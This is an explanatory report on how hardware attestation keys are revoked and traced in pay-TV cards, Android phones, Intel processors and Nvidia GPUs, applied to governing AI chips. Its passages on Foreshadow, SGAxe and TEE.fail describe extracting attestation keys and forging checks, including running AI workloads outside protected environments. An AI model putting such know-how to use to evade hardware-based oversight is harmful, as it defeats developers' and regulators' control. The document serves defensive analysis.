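The simplest form of binding protects the cable between the card and the box. The card encrypts each control word with a *pairing key* that it shares only with the chip in that box, so an eavesdropper can't read the control word. Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) says that attackers had defeated such defences and recovered unencrypted control words. Rambus was selling a replacement, so it had reason to stress the failure.

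A deeper problem, which Farncombe had pointed out six years earlier, is that every subscriber's box still ends up with the same control word. Pirates therefore need to break only one of the new, better protected boxes. They can then feed its control word to older boxes, which accept one from anywhere. The control word could even work in another operator's boxes, because they all contain the same descrambler. For the same reason, replacing the smart cards, the industry's usual remedy for a broken system, no longer helped.

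Roelse's protocol therefore also restricts what a receiving chip will accept. The broadcaster picks a random number $r$ and computes the control word as

$$K = h(r \,\Vert\, PK_A),$$

where $PK_A$ is the broadcaster's public signing key and $h$ is a hash function, which is one-way like $G$ in the disc scheme. The control message carries $r$ instead of $K$. The card, or the software that does its job, encrypts $r$ under a long-term key known to the chip in that particular box, and the chip recovers $r$ and computes $K$ for itself.

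If a pirate now publishes $K$, a chip that follows the protocol doesn't accept it as an input, and nobody can compute $r$ from $K$. If the pirate also publishes $r$, each receiving chip still needs $r$ encrypted under its own long-term key, which the pirate doesn't have. The pirate could give the chip a different long-term key, but would have to sign it with the pirate's own signing key. The chip would then include the pirate's public key in the hash and get the wrong control word.

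Sharing then requires an attack on every receiving chip as well as on the source. A receiver with an unlicensed descrambler can still use $K$ directly, without such an attack. To keep such receivers rare, Roelse relies on licensing and on a newer scrambling algorithm that is difficult to imitate. He also concedes that it may be impossible to identify a broken chip that only receives. His security analysis is theoretical. He reports that a European standard has adopted the protocol, but adoption is little evidence of how well it resists pirates.

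Another part of Roelse's design would suit AI chips well. Each receiver has its own private key, and the central authority holds only the matching public keys. If someone breaks into the authority's systems, the authority can repair them and issue new certificates for the same chips. Roelse says that with earlier protocols, such a breach would mean replacing every decoder in use.

Binding of this kind needs hardware that supports it, so legitimate owners of older equipment may lose service. The Italian satellite platform tivùsat is retiring an older generation of smart cards. In *Gradual shutdown of tivùsat smartcards with Tiger technology*, the receiver maker STRONG warns that a new card will not be enough for some viewers, because their decoders are also too old. Those decoders may show black screens or lose channels.

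### Finding the card that shares

If the operator can't prevent sharing, it can try to find the source card and stop renewing it. As with a cloned disc player, the operator can keep splitting the suspects into groups, watching the pirate network to see which group contains the source. In principle this is quick, because if each test halves the number of suspects, 20 tests will pick out one card among a million.

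To trace a pirate, the operator has to vary whatever the pirate passes on. In *Dynamic Traitor Tracing* (2003), Fiat and Tassa suggest encrypting the same control words under a different key for each group of subscribers. If a pirate distributes one of those keys, it identifies the group, and the operator only has to send some extra control messages. But this doesn't help trace pirates who distribute the control words themselves, because every group decrypts the same ones. To give each group different control words, the operator has to scramble the video separately for each group and broadcast every version. Fiat and Tassa propose doing this for perhaps a tenth of a film, since a copy with a tenth missing is worth little. Two versions of that tenth would add about 10% to the bandwidth.

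Pirates who control several cards are harder to trace. Fiat and Tassa proved that the operator needs at least $p + 1$ versions to identify all $p$ source cards with certainty without accusing anyone else. If a pirate controls cards A and B but not C, and the operator has only two versions, at least two of the three cards must receive the same version, and the pirate can always release that one. However many tests the operator runs, the results will be consistent with the source cards being A and B, A and C, or B and C. With a third version, the operator can determine which pair it is.

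*Tracing unauthorized use of secure modules* (2011), an application published by the European Patent Office, describes another test, which involves sending special messages that make selected cards produce a detectable event, then monitoring the sharing network for that event. A later patent, *Method to identify the origin of a security module* (2016), describes sending one programme as two streams with separate control words. A patent shows that somebody had the idea, but not how many pirates it caught. Meerwald-Stadler wrote in *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* that "little is known" about whether or how companies use tracing algorithms.

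Unusual request patterns are a weaker clue. A household watches a few channels at once, while a card behind a sharing service might have to decrypt control words for dozens, and a card could detect this and refuse. But this check wouldn't catch a pirate who uses one card per channel, because a card decrypts each control word once, whether one viewer receives it or 50,000.

### When pirates send the picture instead

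Faster internet connections have made it practical to send the decrypted video instead of the keys. Gulf News' *How encrypted satellite channels are pirated and their content stolen online* still lists receivers that continuously fetch keys from outside servers among the common methods. But in *Content Security for Live Sports*, Viaccess-Orca, which sells anti-piracy technology, calls illegal restreaming the biggest threat to owners of live sports rights. In November 2026, *Police disrupt 57 illegal IPTV services and trace €26 million in crypto* (Markovic, 2026) reported an operation by police from 11 countries against such services, which deliver television over the internet.

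Binding the control word to a chip does not protect the picture once a pirate has it, but a watermark can still show where the picture came from. One method, similar to the varied scenes on AACS discs, makes two versions of each short segment and sends every account a different sequence of versions. Twenty segments allow just over a million different sequences, though a real system needs more segments to cope with errors and with pirates who mix their copies. According to Fora Soft, a software company, Amazon's encoding service for live video began producing both versions itself in September 2026. Sending each account its own sequence is much easier over the internet, where each viewer has a separate connection, than by satellite.

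For broadcasts, the receiver can add the mark. TV Technology's *Irdeto Tracks Content Pirates* describes a system in which the smart card or another secure device inserts it, so a copy can be traced to the card. The operator needs to send only one version, but must rely on a device the pirate holds to mark the pirate's copy. Irdeto says that its cards are hard to tamper with.

The most recent result comes from Clubber TV, a live sports platform that used watermarks from Stegawave. Advanced Television (2026) reported that the system traced pirated streams to subscriber accounts, and that blocking one account could shut down several illegal services because they shared a source. Stegawave claimed to have detected 100% of streams, but the figure covers only one customer, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

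A football match loses most of its value when it ends, so an operator that finds the source within minutes has protected much of what it was selling. The weights of an AI model may stay valuable for months, so finding the source that quickly would protect much less.

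## Android phones: from shared attestation keys to renewable ones

An Android phone uses its attestation key to convince others, such as a bank, that it is genuine, whereas disc players and satellite decoders use their keys to decrypt content. An AI chip would likewise have to convince a developer that it is genuine before the developer sent it an encrypted model. Google, which develops Android, first had manufacturers put the same attestation key in a large batch of phones, and later began giving each phone its own short-lived certificates.

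### What a phone can prove

Android phones typically keep their most sensitive keys in secure hardware, which is either an isolated part of the main processor or a separate chip. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* explains that remote servers once could not reliably check where a key was stored, because Android accepted whatever the component managing the keys reported. Android 7.0 introduced attestation to fix this.

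Suppose a bank wants to check a customer's phone. Its server sends a random number, and the bank's app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a new key pair. The hardware then signs a certificate for that pair with its attestation key. According to Google's white paper *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), the certificate identifies the app and records the state of the operating system, including whether anyone has unlocked or altered it. The bank follows a chain of signatures from this certificate up to Google's root key. Google's developer guide *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers to run this check on a separate server, since a compromised phone might falsely report that it passed.

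Few apps request these certificates directly. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store keys, found that only 0.98% of the keys apps created came with one. Many apps instead use Play Integrity, a Google service that gives them a verdict on the phone. GrapheneOS, which develops an alternative phone operating system, notes that the strongest verdict depends directly on hardware attestation. Android Authority reports that many banking, payment, medical and gaming apps reject phones that fail the stricter checks.

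### One key in 100,000 phones

If each phone had a permanent attestation key of its own, apps could compare public keys and recognise the same phone everywhere. Google's compatibility rules therefore require manufacturers to share each key among enough phones that it can't identify one. The copy of the rules published by Unplugged, a phone company, gives an acceptable method. The manufacturer uses one key for a whole model, and if it makes more than 100,000 phones, it may use a different key for each 100,000. A model that sold only 30,000 would have a single key, so revoking that key would affect every phone of that model. (Intel addressed the same privacy problem with anonymous group signatures.)

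Google supplied these batch keys, and manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install one in each phone at the factory (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Many companies therefore had to handle secrets that Google's whole system depended on.

Some manufacturers handled the keys badly. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how a batch key can leak. A manufacturer often delivers the key to a phone in a file encrypted for that phone alone, so a copy of the file is useless elsewhere. Phones under development can also accept an unencrypted file. Google forbids unencrypted files in phones for sale, but it can't fully automate checking for them, and if a manufacturer ships one anyway, somebody may copy the key from it.

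Anyone who has the key can sign any statement. An owner who has replaced the phone's operating system can make the phone report that the original is unmodified, and the bank will see a valid signature from a genuine batch. A-SIT Plus reports that copied keys are traded, though many sellers offer keys that Google has already revoked or will soon revoke.

Some people buy leaked keys only so that their banking app will work on a phone they have modified. A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys are poorly suited to mass fraud, because criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked ones and phishing is cheaper. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that attackers use leaked keys to defeat remote identity checks. Licel sells a product that detects such keys, so it has reason to stress the danger.

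Google looks for leaked keys in the attestations it sees and on social media, and researchers also report them. When it finds one, it adds the serial number of the key's certificate to a public list it launched in 2019. The entry marks the certificate as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and can give a reason. Revocation works only if the verifier checks the list.

Honest phones in the batch then fail the check along with the altered ones. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* points out that an owner could lose every service that relies on attestation. Sharing a key also makes this more likely to happen in the first place. If each of $n$ phones has an independent chance $q$ of leaking its key, the chance that someone leaks the shared key is

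$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

Suppose each phone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its key. The owner of a phone with its own key would face a 0.001% risk that the key leaks, but if a batch of 100,000 phones shared one key, the risk would be about 63%. Actual leaks probably cluster among careless manufacturers, so an owner's risk depends heavily on who made the phone.

According to its guide, Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it, but takes longer if it can securely give the affected phones new keys. Google also considers how many phones the revocation would affect, so a leaked batch key can stay valid partly because many honest owners depend on it.

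Estimates differ on how long leaked keys last. A-SIT Plus cites community reports of "days to a couple of weeks" for widely traded keys. Licel says it spots misused keys an average of two months before Google revokes them. Both could be right, since a key that thousands of people use is easier to notice than one that a careful criminal uses rarely. Even a quick revocation doesn't undo what someone has already done with a key, such as opening a bank account with a false attestation.

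### Owners who lost access

Google's guide doesn't give the number of keys on the list. Even a count of the entries wouldn't show how many people they affected, because one entry may cover a few thousand phones or 100,000. Genuine phones have reportedly lost access to services, but none of the reports clearly links the loss to a leaked batch key.

In November 2024, owners of the ASUS ROG Phone 5 complained on the company's forum that they could no longer use Google's payment app (*Rog 5 Google wallet stopped working doesn't meet security*, 2024). ASUS replied that it was working with Google to clarify the situation and recommended other ways to pay in the meantime.

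A larger case involved Google's own Pixel 4, 4a, 5 and 5a phones. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that owners of unmodified phones had lost contactless payments. It also reported that a support representative had put the number affected at 17,000 and said there was no fix. A volunteer expert on Google's forum claimed that Google had found severe security issues in the Pixel 4 range and revoked its cryptographic trust. Google hasn't confirmed this. Support staff instead told one owner that stricter security requirements were the cause, and offered €95 off a new Pixel.

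In May 2025, Google began requiring a security update from the past year for the strongest Play Integrity verdict on phones with Android 13 or later. The Pixel 4 stopped receiving updates in October 2022. But PiunikaWeb also found reports that the older Pixel 3 still passed, which a rule about age alone wouldn't explain.

In July 2026 the same thing happened to some owners of the much newer Pixel 9 and 10. Android Authority's *Google Wallet broken on your Pixel?* (2026) attributed the failure to a bug in an Android 17 update, which Google fixed on its servers. These phones still passed Play Integrity, so a revoked attestation key seems unlikely to be the cause.

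In all these cases, the owners saw much the same message, that the phone did not meet security requirements. They couldn't tell whether Google had revoked a key, changed a rule or made a mistake. A data-centre operator whose chips stopped passing attestation would need a specific reason and someone to contact, especially if a batch revocation had cut off much of the fleet at once.

### A separate key for every phone

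Google's answer was *Remote Key Provisioning*. Each phone has its own permanent key, which it uses only to request certificates from Google's server. Banks and other verifiers see temporary keys instead. Bires (2022) announced the change in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, and the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* sets out the technical design.

1. The secure hardware derives a key pair from a secret unique to that phone. The private key never leaves the hardware. At the factory, the manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google.
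2. Once the phone is online, its secure hardware generates a supply of attestation key pairs. The server sends a random challenge, and the hardware signs a request that contains the challenge and the new public keys.
3. The server checks that the request came from a registered phone and returns certificates for the new keys.
4. When an app asks for an attestation, the phone assigns it one of these keys. Other apps get different keys, so they can't recognise the phone by comparing them.
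5. The phone requests more when its certificates expire or its supply runs out.

No attestation private key passes through the factory, so a careless manufacturer can't leak one. If a temporary key leaks, Google can revoke it without affecting any other phone. Temporary keys also protect privacy, as sharing one key across a batch of phones used to.

Google can also cut off a phone by refusing to renew its certificates. In 2022 Bires wrote that certificates would generally last up to two months. The white paper puts the current interval at 14 days, so a phone that Google stops renewing should lose its last certificate in about two weeks, even if verifiers never check the revocation list.

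Some Android code already relies on this. Chan's *Store certificate revocation status locally* describes a change that lets an offline device accept an attestation it can't check against the revocation list. An attestation qualifies if, for example, every certificate in its chain is at most 32 days old. But a certificate revoked yesterday could still pass offline for weeks. The approach might still suit an isolated AI data centre, where the verifier can't download the latest list either.

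Renewal also lets phones recover from some security flaws. Under the old system, a phone whose batch key was on the list needed a new key, which it couldn't fetch. Bires explains that Google can now stop issuing certificates to phones running software with a known flaw. Presumably a phone can get certificates again once its owner installs the fix, as long as the flaw didn't expose the permanent key.

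Google introduced the system slowly. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning* dates it to Android 12 and says Android 14 turned part of it into a module that Google can update separately. Bires had said it would be mandatory from Android 13, and A-SIT Plus says Android 15, but Google's guide describes it as optional in Android 15 and as the only system for phones that launch with Android 16.

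### What remains exposed

Stealing the phone's permanent key would do the most damage. A clone with that key could keep requesting certificates until Google refused the key. The owner's phone would then lose its certificates too, perhaps for good, because the secret behind the key can't be changed.

How well a phone protects this key depends on its design. In the simplest design, the software in the secure hardware holds the key that signs the requests. In stronger designs, only the first code that runs when the phone starts can use the permanent key, so a flaw in later software shouldn't expose it.

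Manufacturers may also sign certificates for their phones' keys instead of uploading every key. Anyone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could then certify fake phones that the server would accept. Android's developers recommend against this option, and a manufacturer that wants it must first pass a security audit.

The phone also depends on the server. If the server failed for longer than the certificates last, honest phones would run out of valid ones. An isolated AI data centre would have the same problem every two weeks, though a technician might be able to carry the requests out on a drive and bring the certificates back, with an extra trip to fetch the random challenge. The white paper notes that the secure hardware contains no network addresses and only signs a request, so it doesn't matter how the request travels.

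Every request carries one particular phone's signature, which identifies the phone to the server. Bires says Google splits the work so that the server that verifies the phone's key doesn't see the attestation keys, which makes it impossible for Google to match a key to a phone. According to the white paper, the servers also keep no lasting records of what they sign. Outside auditors review how Google runs the system, but a phone's owner has to take the privacy claims largely on trust.

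This privacy makes tracing harder. Suppose Google finds a temporary key in use on an altered phone. It can revoke that key, but if it can't match the key to the phone it was issued to, it doesn't know which phone's renewals to stop, and that phone can request another key. The white paper says that Google can stop supplying keys to compromised phones, which should work when the permanent key leaks or the fault lies in a known version of the software. It is less clear how this would work for a single phone that Google can identify only by its temporary keys.

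AI chips could avoid this problem, because a data centre has much less need than a person to hide which device signed a statement. The authority could record which chip received each certificate, and look up the chip when a certificate leaked. The same records would show where many chips were and how often they came online, which their owners might not want a government or competitor to know.

GrapheneOS recommends *pinning*, in which a service stores the key of a particular phone and checks for the same key next time. Someone with a key leaked from another phone then can't impersonate the registered phone. Data-centre operators could do this fairly easily by registering each accelerator when they install it.

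### The new root certificate

A verifier trusts a certificate chain only if it ends in a root certificate that the verifier already has. Google began issuing certificates under a new root on 1 February 2026, and phones with Remote Key Provisioning were to use only that root by 10 April. Their owners didn't have to do anything, because the phones received the new chains with their regular renewals. Replacing the root for so many devices in ten weeks would have been impossible with keys fixed at the factory.

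The main risk was that verifiers would not update in time. Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, warned that any system that had not added the new root by the deadline would reject most modern phones but still accept old ones.

Phones with factory keys can't move to the new root, so they keep using the old one indefinitely, and verifiers have to accept both. Batch keys will remain a risk as long as services accept these phones. A-SIT Plus says services with high security needs could reasonably require Remote Key Provisioning. But it also stresses that many older phones protect their keys well, and a service that refused the old root would reject those phones along with the leaked keys.

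## Intel processors: revoking a chip without knowing which one it is

Google protected the privacy of phone owners by having many phones share one attestation key, so a single leak could disqualify a whole batch. Intel instead gave each processor its own key, but designed the signatures so that nobody could tell which processor had made them. The scheme, *Enhanced Privacy ID* (EPID), could revoke a chip that nobody had identified. Intel has since stopped using EPID to attest its processors and now gives each chip an ordinary certificate that identifies it.

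Both systems serve a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a processor that hides data from the rest of the machine and from whoever runs it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can stop a cloud provider from seeing a customer's computation and sign an attestation that it ran the customer's code. Intel sells two kinds. SGX protects part of a program in an *enclave*, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. A customer who accepts a forged attestation may send secret data, or the weights of an AI model, to a machine that doesn't protect them.

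### Signing as one of a group

Under EPID, an issuer creates a group of chips that share a single public key. Each chip has a different private key, but anyone can check its signatures against the group's public key. The verifier learns that some member of the group signed, but not which one, and can't tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, Brickell and Li (2007), who both worked at Intel, compare this to a driving licence that proves its holder's age to a restaurant without letting the restaurant recognise the licence the next night. According to Intel, billions of devices make EPID signatures, including most of its platforms manufactured since 2008.

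Each private key contains a secret number, $f$. To sign a message, the chip picks a random number $B$, called the base, and includes in the signature both $B$ and

$$K = B^f \bmod p,$$

where $p$ is a large prime and "mod $p$" means the remainder after dividing by $p$. Computing $K$ is easy, but there is no known practical way to work back from $K$ to $f$. Because the chip uses a new base each time, its signatures look unrelated. It also attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the verifier of a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The statement here is that the chip holds a key from the issuer and used the $f$ in that key to compute $K$.

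### Three revocation lists

The issuer can revoke chips in three ways, which Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation* sets out.

| List | What the issuer needs | Who is excluded | Extra work for honest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | The copied key | The chip and its clones | None |
| Signatures | One signature made with the copied key | The chip and its clones | One proof per entry, for every signature |
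| Groups | The group's public key | Every chip in the group | They need a new group |

The private-key list holds leaked keys, such as those posted on a website. For each listed $f$, the verifier computes $B^f$ and rejects the signature if the result is $K$. The same test identifies every signature the chip made before the revocation. Brickell and Li intended this loss of anonymity as a penalty, but it would equally affect an owner whose key was stolen.

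Intel expects to revoke whole groups only rarely. It might do so if the key that issues new memberships leaked, or if all the chips in a group shared a critical flaw. Revoking a group would affect honest owners in much the same way as revoking an Android batch key.

### Excluding a chip that nobody has identified

EPID's predecessor, Direct Anonymous Attestation, had only the private-key method unless users gave up some anonymity. A thief who never published the copied key could therefore keep using it. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) gives an example of how the signature list deals with this. A server gives each genuine chip its own key for decrypting films. A pirate uses a stolen EPID key to obtain one of these film keys, then hides the film key in a copying program. Investigators who find the program can extract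 the film key and look up which EPID signature the server received in exchange for it. They can then put that signature on the list, even though they still don't know the stolen EPID key or which chip it came from.

From then on, every chip in the group has to prove that it did not make that signature. Suppose $p = 23$, the compromised chip's secret is 3, and it signed with base 2. Then $K = 2^3 = 8$, and the list contains the pair (2, 8).

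An honest chip with secret 7 needs to show that its secret doesn't turn 2 into 8. It could compute $2^7 \bmod 23 = 13$ and send that, but then it would send 13 every time it met this entry, and verifiers would soon recognise it. So the chip disguises the numbers first. It picks a random $x$, say 4, and raises both numbers in the pair to that power:

$$U = 2^4 \bmod 23 = 16, \qquad V = 8^4 \bmod 23 = 2.$$

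Then it raises $U$ to the power of its own secret:

$$W = 16^7 \bmod 23 = 18.$$

$V$ and $W$ differ, so this chip did not make the listed signature. Next time it might pick $x = 5$ and send 9, 16 and 4 instead of 16, 2 and 18. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could connect the two sets. With $x = 4$, the compromised chip gets $W = 16^3 \bmod 23 = 2$, the same as $V$. The two will match for any $x$ it picks, so it can't get through by choosing another. It also can't use a false secret, because it must give a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same $f$ to compute $W$ and the $K$ in its new signature.

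Listing one signature revokes the chip that made it and all its clones, since they share the same secret. The chip can check its secret against the list before it signs, so its owner can find out that it was revoked, but nobody else learns which chip was revoked.

The honest members of the group bear much of the cost. In the 2010 design, an ordinary signature takes the chip four exponentiations (the slow step, raising a number to a very large power), and each entry on the list adds three. With $n$ entries, a signature takes

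$$4 + 3n$$

exponentiations, which comes to 34 for a list of ten and 604 for a list of 200. Nobody can tell whether two suspect signatures came from the same chip, so several of those entries may be for one culprit. Intel shortens the list where it can. If the private key behind a listed signature turns up, Intel moves the revocation to the private-key list, where it costs honest chips nothing.

Brickell and Li suggested keeping the groups small. If at most 2% of the chips in a group of 10,000 were ever revoked, the revocation list would stay below about 200 entries. But a verifier always learns which group a chip belongs to, so a smaller group reveals more about the chip. The issuer could also start a new group and invite every chip that hasn't been revoked, though that would include any chip whose compromise nobody had noticed.

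Signatures will probably be larger and take longer to produce if they must withstand quantum computers. *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026) cites one recent scheme that takes nearly 90 seconds to produce an 11.8 MB signature when the revocation list has 1,000 entries. The paper's own design is much more compact, but it still sends one number for each entry.

### When the signature list doesn't help

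The method works only if someone can connect a leak to a signature. This was possible in the pirate's case because each chip received a different film key. If the pirate had published the decrypted film instead, there would have been no signature to look up.

The verifier may also never see the leaker's signatures. If a developer hears that someone is selling access through a stolen key, but the buyers use it only with other companies' services, the developer has no signature to report. Even if another company has one, the list protects only verifiers who use the latest version, and the chip also needs that version before it can sign.

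Full anonymity can also hide heavy use of a single stolen key. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) points out that a thief could use one extracted key to collect many film keys, because the server couldn't tell that the requests came from the same source. The paper's remedy is to make the signatures linkable. If a verifier has every chip use the same base, derived from the verifier's name, a chip produces the same $K$ on each visit. The verifier can then count that chip's requests or block it, without asking honest chips for extra proofs. A different verifier uses a different base and gets a different $K$, so the two can't link their records of the same chip. Brickell and Li report that privacy advocates disliked an earlier version of this option because it let a verifier link a user's transactions.

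EPID's designers argued in 2010 that there was no reason to revoke a stolen chip, because it was still a valid platform and EPID authenticates hardware, not its user. An export regulator would want to revoke a smuggled chip even though the hardware is valid. The 2007 design included a method that might suit this purpose. When a chip joined the group, the issuer recorded a value computed from the chip's secret, and could later use that value to exclude the chip without knowing the secret. The regulator could use this method to exclude a chip reported as smuggled while the others stayed anonymous.

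### The Foreshadow keys

Brickell and Li expected revocation to be rare, partly because they thought a thief would need a physical attack to get a key out of well-designed hardware. But Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, extracted the long-term attestation keys from Intel's own enclaves using only software. With these keys they could forge attestations for any enclave, including one that didn't protect its data.

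Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the extracted keys affected millions of devices. A few keys could affect so many partly because EPID signatures are anonymous, showing only the signer's group. If a verifier knew that a key had leaked but had neither the key nor one of its signatures, it couldn't tell forgeries from the group's genuine signatures and would have to trust all of them or none.

### Certificates that identify each chip

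Intel's newer system, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), uses the ordinary certificates that EPID was designed to avoid. Intel certifies a key for each processor, and the processor uses that key to certify a second key, which signs its attestations. To revoke a chip, Intel puts its certificate on a public list, and a verifier only has to look it up. Unrevoked chips don't have to prove anything about the revoked ones, so the list can grow without slowing them down. Intel has enlarged the program that checks attestations so that it can handle a long revocation list, though its release notes don't give the number of chips revoked.

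Under EPID, a service sent each attestation to Intel for checking. Intel says that data-centre customers moved to DCAP because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. Intel's large server processors have supported only DCAP since the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips. On Intel's forum, Armin, a user considering the switch, accepted the loss of some privacy guarantees and was told that each service provider had to build its own system for checking attestations.

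Intel shut down its EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025, explaining that many of the products that used it were no longer supported. Older processors that supported only EPID could presumably no longer get an Intel-backed attestation after that date, even if nobody had ever compromised them. These chips were stranded because Intel retired a service, not because a key leaked.

### Repairing a flaw with an update

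Intel uses *TCB recovery* for flaws that all chips of one model share, because revoking individual certificates is a poor response to them. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold, including the processor's microcode (its lowest-level software) and some of Intel's own enclaves. Its parts have security version numbers.

When Intel fixes a flaw, it issues an update with a higher version number. The key that Intel certifies depends on both a secret in the chip and the version number, so the updated chip gets a new key and a new certificate. The old software can't compute the new key. Intel then publishes which versions are current, and verifiers can reject the rest. A thief who used the flaw to copy the old key can still sign with it, but only as a chip that hasn't installed the update.

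This lets honest owners recover without new hardware if they can get the update and install it in time. Until they do, they look the same as an attacker who has deliberately kept the old version. Verifiers can therefore allow a grace period, for which Intel provides guidance, but a stolen key stays useful until it ends.

Intel has also postponed enforcement. In *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, a post on the company's forum, Sahira_Intel announced a delay in enforcing updates from 2022, with a target of no later than 18 April 2023. Partners had given feedback on the plan, and some of the affected products were showing faults. A regulator enforcing updates on AI chips would probably face similar pressure, especially if an update made a large cluster unreliable.

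Owners of old processors may have no update to install. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* says the company may not assess whether a flaw affects products it no longer supports. *SGAxe*, a paper published after *Foreshadow*, also reported extracting an attestation key from a genuine Intel enclave that had all of Intel's countermeasures against this class of attack.

### TEE.fail: keys from fully updated servers

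In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which an update doesn't fix. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. In some cases the keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted. The attacker needs physical access to the server.

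The stolen keys also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. The keys came from the processors, but a protected GPU works alongside a protected virtual machine, which the customer verifies through the processor's attestation. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's attestation reports weren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could run AI workloads outside the protected environment while the checks still passed. A scheme for revoking AI chips would also have to cover the processors used to verify them.

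The researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025, according to CyberInsider. Intel replied that physical attacks of this type remained outside the scope of its products' protections (*TEE.fail*, 2025). SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Excluding physical attacks matters more for rules on AI chips, because the attacker may be the chip's owner.

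TCB recovery can't solve the problem because the weakness is in these processors' memory encryption, which is built into the hardware. An attacker could install any update and then extract the new key, just as they could extract replacement keys from an unrepaired disc player. Revoking the certificate of the attacker's machine would work only if someone knew which machine it was.

The remaining option would be to distrust every processor with the weakness. Intel lists its fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line as affected, and two earlier physical attacks applied to the third generation. Distrusting them all would exclude nearly every honest data centre that uses Intel's protection.

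### Whether a verifier could have noticed

A verifier can't detect a good forgery by examining the attestation alone. *SGAxe* points out that the attestation key is all that separates a genuine enclave from a malicious program imitating one. The imitation can even report the latest version numbers, because the machine the key came from had them.

A pattern across many attestations might expose the thief. Under DCAP, a service could notice that one processor appeared to be running in six countries or doing the work of a thousand machines. With pinning, it could also refuse unfamiliar processors. EPID makes both harder, because with random bases a thousand clones of one chip look the same as a thousand different chips.

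These checks catch careless thieves and large resellers. They wouldn't catch an owner who extracts the key from a registered server and uses it only to lie about that server, because the right processor would appear in the right place, doing a normal amount of work. Someone would have to inspect the machine to detect this. A cloud customer can choose a provider whose physical security it trusts, but a regulator checking a hostile owner would need inspectors on site, or hardware that shows when it has been tampered with.

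### Anonymity or tracing

Brickell and Li objected to per-chip certificates for the same privacy reasons that led Google to use batch keys. They also rejected the compromise in most group signature schemes, which keep signers anonymous to verifiers but let a central authority identify the signer of any signature. Such an authority could follow a person's activity without that person ever finding out. With EPID, people whose chips are not on a revocation list can be confident that nobody, including Intel, is tracing them.

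That assurance was strongest in the original design, where each chip chose its own $f$ and the issuer never saw it. For devices that received their keys in bulk, Intel says a subsidiary generated the private keys and supplied them to manufacturers. Anyone who kept a copy of those keys could recognise every signature made with them, so device owners had to trust the subsidiary and the manufacturer to delete them.

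The privacy argument seems strong for consumer devices, because a laptop's signatures could reveal a lot about its owner. It is weaker for AI chips in data centres, and the case for tracing them is stronger. Under EPID, a regulator that found a suspect signature could revoke the chip that made it, but couldn't learn who owned the chip, whether the owner had copied the key on purpose, or which building to inspect.

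## Nvidia GPUs: finding the chip whose key was copied

Like Intel processors under DCAP, each of Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs has its own key and a certificate that identifies it. Revocation is therefore simple once somebody knows which key leaked. Noticing the leak is harder, because signatures made with a copied key are as valid as the original chip's.

The keys that researchers extracted in 2025 came from Intel and AMD processors. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its GPUs' protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and that laboratory equipment might recover a GPU's key.

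### From the GPU's key to a verdict

Nvidia fuses an identity key into each GPU, and the GPU loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). These features support *Confidential Computing*, Nvidia's name for extending a processor's TEE to the GPU. Nvidia introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept it in Blackwell. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that the private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine.

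Suppose a developer wants to run an encrypted model on someone else's GPU.

1. The verifier picks a random number and has the host machine pass it to the GPU.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, signs the measurements together with the random number, and returns them with a chain of five certificates that leads back to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, or a verifier that the customer runs, checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.
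4. The verifier asks Nvidia's certificate-status server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
5. If the GPU and the processor beside it both pass, the developer releases the key that decrypts the model.

The result includes the GPU's model and a number unique to that GPU. Nvidia doesn't try to hide which chip signed, so tracing a misused certificate to a chip is easy. Finding out who has the chip now may still take an investigation.

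### What a revoked GPU can still do

The status server returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*. The attestation result can include a reason for the revocation, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes a separate warning for certificates that Nvidia has put on hold. In certificate systems, a hold is usually a suspension that can be lifted, which could be useful when Nvidia suspects a clone but doesn't yet know whether the owner is at fault.

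Drivers and firmware have their own certificates, so Nvidia can revoke a flawed version without revoking any GPU. The owner then has to switch to a version that is still valid. If a GPU itself is revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using it and get a replacement.

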